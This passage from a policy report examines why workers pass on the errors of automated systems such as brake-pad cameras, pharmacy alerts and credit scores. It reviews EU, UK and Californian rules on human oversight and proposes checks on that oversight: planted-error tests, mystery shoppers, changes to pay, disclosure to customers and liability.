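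Pharmacists probably dismiss important warnings mainly because of alert fatigue and lack of time. Pay probably contributes where it rewards speed. Confidence in this explanation is moderate because much of the evidence on time pressure comes from untested allegations.

Lack of time and knowledge best explains why support agents in call centers accepted wrong AI suggestions, but this is tentative because the Alibaba study didn't establish their reasons. For Assurance's sales agents, the effects of pay and lack of authority can't be separated.

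Deference is the best explanation only for the savings bank's bankers, and the evidence there is weak. They moved their judgments toward the AI's rating after seeing it, although they were paid for accuracy and had nothing to sell. But the AI was at least as accurate as they were, so following it may have been good judgment. Deference may well be more common than this suggests, since in most of the workplaces nobody asked the workers whether they believed the AI. Misplaced trust is easier to see in experiments, where researchers can remove sales targets and give people enough time.

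## What oversight would catch the errors

Workers pass on errors for different reasons, and the law deals with some much better than others. European, British and Californian rules on automated decisions focus on whether a person had the authority and knowledge to change the outcome. They barely address how the employer pays that person, and they don't cover most sales recommendations.

### When a score counts as the decision

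Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorized by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Even then, the person can usually contest the result and ask for a human to intervene.

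In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for companies to avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions by having an employee click "approve" on whatever the computer decides. The case concerned SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau. A lender had refused a woman credit after receiving her SCHUFA score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied scores and that lenders made the decisions. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the woman would have had no way to learn how her score was produced, because the lender didn't know and SCHUFA didn't have to tell her.

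After this judgment, what workers do with a score matters more than what their job description says. The Chinese loan officers approved many applicants against the AI's advice, so their decisions would probably fall outside Article 22. The consultants at the large German bank could only type in the customer's details, so their decisions would fall within it. The court didn't say how often a lender has to follow a score to count as drawing strongly on it. A high rate of agreement wouldn't prove that it does, because a good officer and a good model will often agree.

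The European Commission has proposed loosening Article 22. The campaign group EDRi (2026) objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. According to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*, an early compromise draft among the member states dropped that change. The member states agreed on their position on October 21, 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), and will next negotiate with the European Parliament (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). The old wording applies for now.

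A newer EU directive on consumer credit is more specific. According to *Explaining Explainability* (Bauer, Gill and colleagues, 2025), a borrower whom a lender assesses automatically can demand a clear explanation from a person, including the logic of the assessment, and can request a review of the decision. Member states were due to apply the directive from November 20, 2026. The German bank's refusals are almost exactly the kind of decision it covers. A consultant who invented a new income threshold would not be giving the explanation it requires.

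### The AI Act's later start

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output. Under Article 26, the company using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

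None of this is in force yet. The European Union's amending regulation of July 2026 set a start date of December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the act, including credit assessment, according to the National Law Review. AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, has until August 2, 2028. A private company's system already in use by the relevant date is exempt unless its design changes significantly afterward. The German bank's loan software, which dates from 2017, could therefore stay outside Article 14 for years.

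Other German lenders may fall outside the AI Act because their systems aren't AI in the legal sense. *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), from the Berlin research institute HIIG, found that most of these systems still follow fixed if-then rules, and the Act isn't meant to cover software that only carries out human-written rules. Some bank employees the institute interviewed didn't know which kind of system they were using. They would have trouble meeting any legal standard that requires them to understand the system's limits.

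### What counts as meaningful involvement

In the UK, Articles 22A to 22D replaced Article 22 on February 5, 2026, according to Erskine-Fox in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. The new articles are more permissive, but they define a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement", so a decision that a person approves with a token click still counts as solely automated.

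The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), published draft guidance on that phrase in March 2026. According to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the person must consider the relevant data, understand the system's logic and limitations, and have the discretion and authority to change the outcome. They must do this in every case, before the decision takes effect. Someone who only enters data doesn't count, which would rule out the German consultants. Hertz's review of disputed bills wouldn't count either, because it comes too late. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* calls a review after the decision "human intervention", a safeguard that customers can request.

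A statutory code on AI and automated decisions is still to come. The regulator was collecting evidence for it until November 20, 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*).

The draft criteria don't mention pay, so a loan officer with good training, full authority and a bonus for every approval could meet all of them. The regulator's older advice came closer to addressing incentives. One ICO post told organizations to give staff the "authority, incentives and support" to override the system. Another, summarized in Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), said reviewers must be confident that nobody will penalize them for overriding it. That post also recommended regular monitoring to flag reviewers who routinely agree with the system and can't show that they assessed its output.

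California approved its own rules in September 2025, and companies must comply with the requirements for automated decisions in 2027. Bauer and colleagues list requirements for a risk assessment, notice before use, a chance to opt out and a way to appeal. The rules apply when technology replaces or substantially replaces human judgment in significant decisions about matters such as lending, housing, jobs and health care. A company can avoid the rules if a worker who knows how to interpret the output reviews it along with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. Many bank loans may be exempt anyway, because California's privacy law doesn't apply to data that a federal financial privacy law already covers.

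### Which of the eight cases the rules would cover

Most of the eight cases happened outside the jurisdictions where these rules apply. The table shows how the rules would most likely apply to each case if it had happened in those jurisdictions after the rules took effect. Several entries are uncertain because no court has ruled on cases like these.

| Case | EU Article 22 and its UK replacement | EU AI Act, Article 14 | California's rules |
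|---|---|---|---|
| Dealership cameras | Unlikely | No | No |
| Hertz damage bills | Possibly, since nobody reviews the bill first | No | Probably not |
| Pharmacy warnings | Unlikely, since the pharmacist decides | Possibly, if the software is an AI medical device | Unlikely |
| Prompts that a manufacturer paid for | Unlikely, since the doctor decides | Possibly, if the software is an AI medical device | Unlikely |
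| Call-center suggestions | Unlikely | No | Unlikely |
| Refusals at the large German bank | Yes | Yes, if the design changes significantly | Yes, unless the data are exempt |
| Investment advice at the savings bank | Unlikely, since the customer decides | Possibly, since the AI rated borrowers | Unlikely |
| Small-business loans in Zhejiang | Depends on how heavily officers rely on the AI | Yes, if the borrower is an individual | Unlikely, if officers really review each case |

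These rules protect people much better when a computer refuses them something than when it is used to sell them something. The ICO says a decision has to involve some evaluation of personal information, but a brake camera evaluates a car, and the customer then decides whether to buy. There are borderline exceptions. The same guidance treats a bank's automatic offer of a higher credit limit as lacking meaningful human involvement. It also lists issuing a "charge" among decisions with a legal effect, which might cover a damage bill, although the word seems to refer to official penalties.

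Ordinary consumer law covers an adviser who lies about a customer's brakes, but someone has to discover the lie. An adviser who believes the camera's mistaken result and passes it on to the customer is not lying.

### The argument that human oversight makes things worse

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examines 41 such policies and argues that people mostly can't do what the policies expect, because they are poor at judging how good an algorithm is and when to override it. An agency can then justify adopting a flawed or controversial tool by pointing to a safeguard that doesn't work. When something goes wrong, the policies also help make the front-line worker a "moral crumple zone", someone blamed for an error they had little power to prevent.

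Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one at all and to produce evidence that its planned form of oversight works. The public would then review and approve the plan.

The evidence on human reviewers is less uniformly bad than Green's argument requires. People who reviewed court cases with an AI assistant caught most of its mistakes, and loan evaluators who could see an algorithm's reasons chose better when to overrule it. The work of Sterz and colleagues suggests that oversight fails when particular conditions are missing, such as authority or suitable motives, which an employer could supply. A fully automated process also has nobody to make an exception. One adviser told HIIG he would never have thought the bank could give a mortgage to a couple of parents on parental leave, but a caseworker told him to process the application manually.

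That exception was possible because the caseworker had the power to make it, which fits both Green's view and his critics'. They disagree largely about whether good oversight is common enough to rely on, and companies seldom measure it. The ICO (2026) found that organizations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. Green seems right that whoever relies on a human check should have to show that it works. A dealership could reasonably have to show how many of a brake camera's mistakes its advisers catch, though a public vote on every camera would be absurd.

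### Logging what workers change

The cheapest first step is to log what the system recommended, what the worker did, and whether any difference between the two made a sale more likely. Most software already stores some of this. The log should keep every attempt, unlike the European bank's official records, which kept only the last one. Most of the expense is paying someone to read the log.

Requiring workers to give a written reason only when they override the AI's recommendation makes agreeing easier than overriding. Requiring one for a random sample of agreements too would reduce that difference in effort. A log of these decisions cannot show by itself which recommendations were wrong.

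### Planting errors in a test

A company can avoid this problem by creating the errors itself. Suppose a dealership group holds a training session where it shows advisers photographs of cars that its mechanics have already measured, along with 100 recommendations it knows are wrong. If the advisers stop 10, their catch rate is 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5% to 17%. The sample is too small to distinguish a rate of 8% from one of 12%, but it practically rules out that advisers catch half of the camera's mistakes. If only a few advisers took the test, the true uncertainty would be larger, because one careless person could account for many of the misses.

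Suppose the same advisers override 10% of recommendations in their ordinary work, and the camera is wrong 5% of the time. Out of 1,000 recommendations, 50 are wrong and the advisers override 100. Those 100 could include all 50 errors. But if the advisers catch only 10% of errors, as in the test, they override 5 wrong recommendations and 95 correct ones. That is 10% of each group, no better than choosing at random. Because the override rate is 10% in both cases, it doesn't show how many errors the advisers catch.

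The test should include correct recommendations too, or an adviser who rejected everything would get a perfect score. It should also contain errors in both directions. If advisers stopped 1 of 50 planted errors that called for needless new pads and 9 of 50 that passed worn ones, the gap would suggest that the prospect of a sale was affecting their judgment. A gap that large would occur by chance less than 2% of the time if they treated both kinds alike. Stopping 5 of each would suggest deference or lack of knowledge instead.

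No real customer should be part of this test. At a catch rate of 10%, 90 of the 100 planted errors would get through, and 90 people would pay for brakes they didn't need or, in a pharmacy, go home with drugs that are dangerous together. They wouldn't have agreed to take part, and most would have no way of noticing the error. A refund could make up for the unneeded brakes, but it couldn't undo kidney failure caused by the drugs. Airport security plants errors during live work by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags, but missing one of these images doesn't let a real weapon onto a plane. A pharmacy could run a similar test with a prescription for an invented patient, provided that nobody could collect the drugs.

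Testing 100 recommendations at two minutes each takes only a little over three hours of staff time, plus the work of inspecting the cars. Planted errors might also keep people alert. Suppose the system makes one mistake in 100 recommendations, and the company adds four more where they can't do harm and pays a small bonus for each catch. Workers who check would then earn the bonus five times as often as they would without the planted errors.

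The test's main weakness is that an adviser in training loses nothing by rejecting a recommendation. The test measures which errors workers can catch, but they may let more through when rejecting a recommendation would cost them commission. Workers also tend to be more careful when they know someone is watching. Paying the usual commission during the test would help with the first problem but not the second.

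### Mystery shoppers

An undercover visit tests workers under their normal pay and workload, again without using a real customer. Such visits have changed companies' behavior. Sears dropped its commissions after California's investigation, and CVS upgraded its alert system after the Chicago Tribune's tests.

Those tests couldn't separate the computer's mistakes from the worker's, but a company that sends mystery shoppers to its own branches can, because it has the computer's original output. If the scan passed the brake pads and the adviser sold new ones anyway, the adviser introduced the error. If the scan wrongly flagged the pads, the adviser failed to catch the scan's error. A regulator could make the same comparison if it had the power to demand the scan results.

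Each mystery shopper visit requires a car in known condition, an expert to inspect it beforehand and most of someone's day, so it is hard to visit one garage often enough to judge it. A garage that oversells to one customer in five has about a one-in-three chance of getting through five visits without being caught. Mystery shoppers work well for repairs, prescriptions and insurance calls. They work less well for loans, because a false application might be illegal, and for investments, because nobody can say in advance which one is right.

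### Paying workers for being right

Better measurement won't achieve much if workers still earn more by letting errors through. The simplest fix is to pay advisers the same whether they tell a customer that the brake pads are fine or that they need replacing, which is the principle behind equal markups. Advisers might then put less effort into selling repairs that customers need, and a dealer may not want to give up the revenue from repairs they don't.

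A company could instead keep the commission but take money back for mistakes. If an adviser earns $8 from a needless repair and the company reinspects one car in 20, the penalty has to exceed $160 to make passing on a known error unprofitable. A penalty that large would be harsh on an adviser who had made an honest mistake, and advisers might stop recommending borderline repairs that were needed. Reinspecting one car in four would lower the threshold to $32, but inspectors would have to check five times as many cars.

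The penalty should depend on whether the advice was wrong. If advisers lost money whenever a customer returned a part, they would have a reason to discourage returns, which is the problem with the chargebacks that Canada banned.

Counting quality alongside volume is a compromise, but the Chinese lender's mixed results after July 2024 suggest that employers may have to remove any part of the evaluation that still rewards speed.

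### Showing customers what the machine found

If customers can see the machine's output, workers can no longer hide where an error came from. The repair shop could message the woman that a camera estimated 4 millimeters of brake pad, that the shop recommends replacement below 5, and that nobody has measured the pads by hand. The message would cost almost nothing, and she would know what to ask. The software should send it to her directly, so that no worker can withhold it as the German consultants did.

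European courts are moving this way for credit. Bauer and colleagues describe an Austrian woman who couldn't get a mobile phone contract because the credit bureau Dun & Bradstreet had given her a negative score. She later received a very good score, but the bureau cited trade secrets and wouldn't fully explain the first one. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles behind her score, and that trade secrecy isn't an absolute defense.

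Bauer and colleagues think the court meant an explanation of why a particular person got her score, so that she could learn what to change. That would have helped the German bank's customers much more than "unstable financial situation". But such an explanation is hard to produce for a complicated model, and it can be technically accurate but too generic to help. Bauer and colleagues propose having a trusted intermediary between consumers and scoring companies write the explanations, which would at least take the job away from a company with something to hide.

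A more basic limit of disclosure is that many customers can't judge what they see. The message to the woman would help most if it prompted her to take the car elsewhere.

### Second opinions

A second reviewer helps only to the extent that they are independent. If the first worker catches 10% of errors and the second catches half of the rest, together they catch 55%. If the second only reads the first one's notes and agrees, the total remains 10%. The second reviewer should record a judgment before seeing the AI's result or the first worker's conclusion, be able to examine the car and not just the photograph, and earn nothing from the sale. A rival garage meets the first two conditions but not the last.

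According to HIIG, German lenders commonly use a traffic-light system in which green means approval, red means refusal and yellow sends the case to a risk analyst. Front-desk staff can't change a red or green result. It makes sense to spend the analysts' time on uncertain cases, but this leaves nobody checking the red and green results for mistakes. Sending the analysts a small random sample of those cases as well, without telling them which were which, would show how often the results are wrong.

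Expert time is the main cost. Having an expert review every case is easy to justify for a mortgage, a $2,000 repair, or a combination of drugs that could kill someone. It is hard to justify for a $40 wiper blade, so experts would have to review only a sample of those sales.

### Making the company and the software maker pay

Liability gives the people who buy and build these systems a reason to adopt the other measures. The dealer and the vendor can change the camera's threshold and the commission plan, which the worker has little control over. Prosecutors brought a case against a software maker, Practice Fusion, but they had incriminating emails, and an ordinary error doesn't leave that kind of evidence.

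Customers rarely sue over harm they haven't noticed. Suppose a dealer sells 1,000 needless repairs at $400 each, and ten customers find out and get refunds. The dealer gives back $4,000 and keeps $396,000. Damages in individual cases won't deter the dealer, but a regulator could test a random sample of cars, estimate the total overcharge, and base a fine on it.

Europe's revised product liability directive treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. It covers injury, property damage and loss of data, but not purely financial loss. It could help a patient harmed by software that missed a drug interaction, but not a driver who bought brake pads too early. Contracts between vendors and their customers can also shift the cost, and a company facing a large claim may prefer to blame the employee. A rule making the company liable whenever its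 worker followed the system in good faith would prevent that.

### Choosing a measure for each reason

When workers lack the authority to change the AI's decision, as at Hertz's branches and the large German bank, training them or changing their pay won't help. Someone has to be able to change the decision before it takes effect, and data protection regulators in the EU and UK can already require this when the decision is significant enough. Making the company liable would help in other cases.

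When workers pass on errors because of how they are paid, the employer could change the pay plan immediately, but it profits from the current one. Outside pressure is more realistic. Financial regulators can act against lenders and brokers, as Canadian regulators did over chargebacks. Agencies that settle with a company can require a new pay plan and regular undercover visits. Logs that show the direction of the errors would help agencies choose whom to investigate. More training would probably do little, since these workers may already recognize the errors.

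Planted errors and blind second opinions address deference by showing people how often the machine is wrong and giving them practice in disagreeing with it. Software makers could build such tests into their products. The AI Act requires overseers to stay aware of automation bias, which would give European regulators grounds to ask for evidence that the requirement is working. Warnings alone cost less, but they don't show people how many errors they have missed.

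No single remedy will help every worker who lacks the time or knowledge to catch errors. Pharmacists need fewer irrelevant warnings and enough time to read the rest, and state pharmacy boards and Medicaid programs can demand both. Support agents need to see the policy an AI suggestion is based on. When a manufacturer pays for a prompt, the prompt should name the sponsor, and someone outside the company should approve it.

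Dealerships have the weakest oversight relative to their sales incentives. None of the four sets of rules is likely to apply to them, and the dealers and vendors who hold the data have little reason to publish it. Carmakers could require tests as a condition of a franchise, but they have a conflict of interest because they also sell the parts. A state consumer agency like the one that investigated Sears has no such conflict. It could start by measuring the tread on a few cars and demanding the original scans for comparison.
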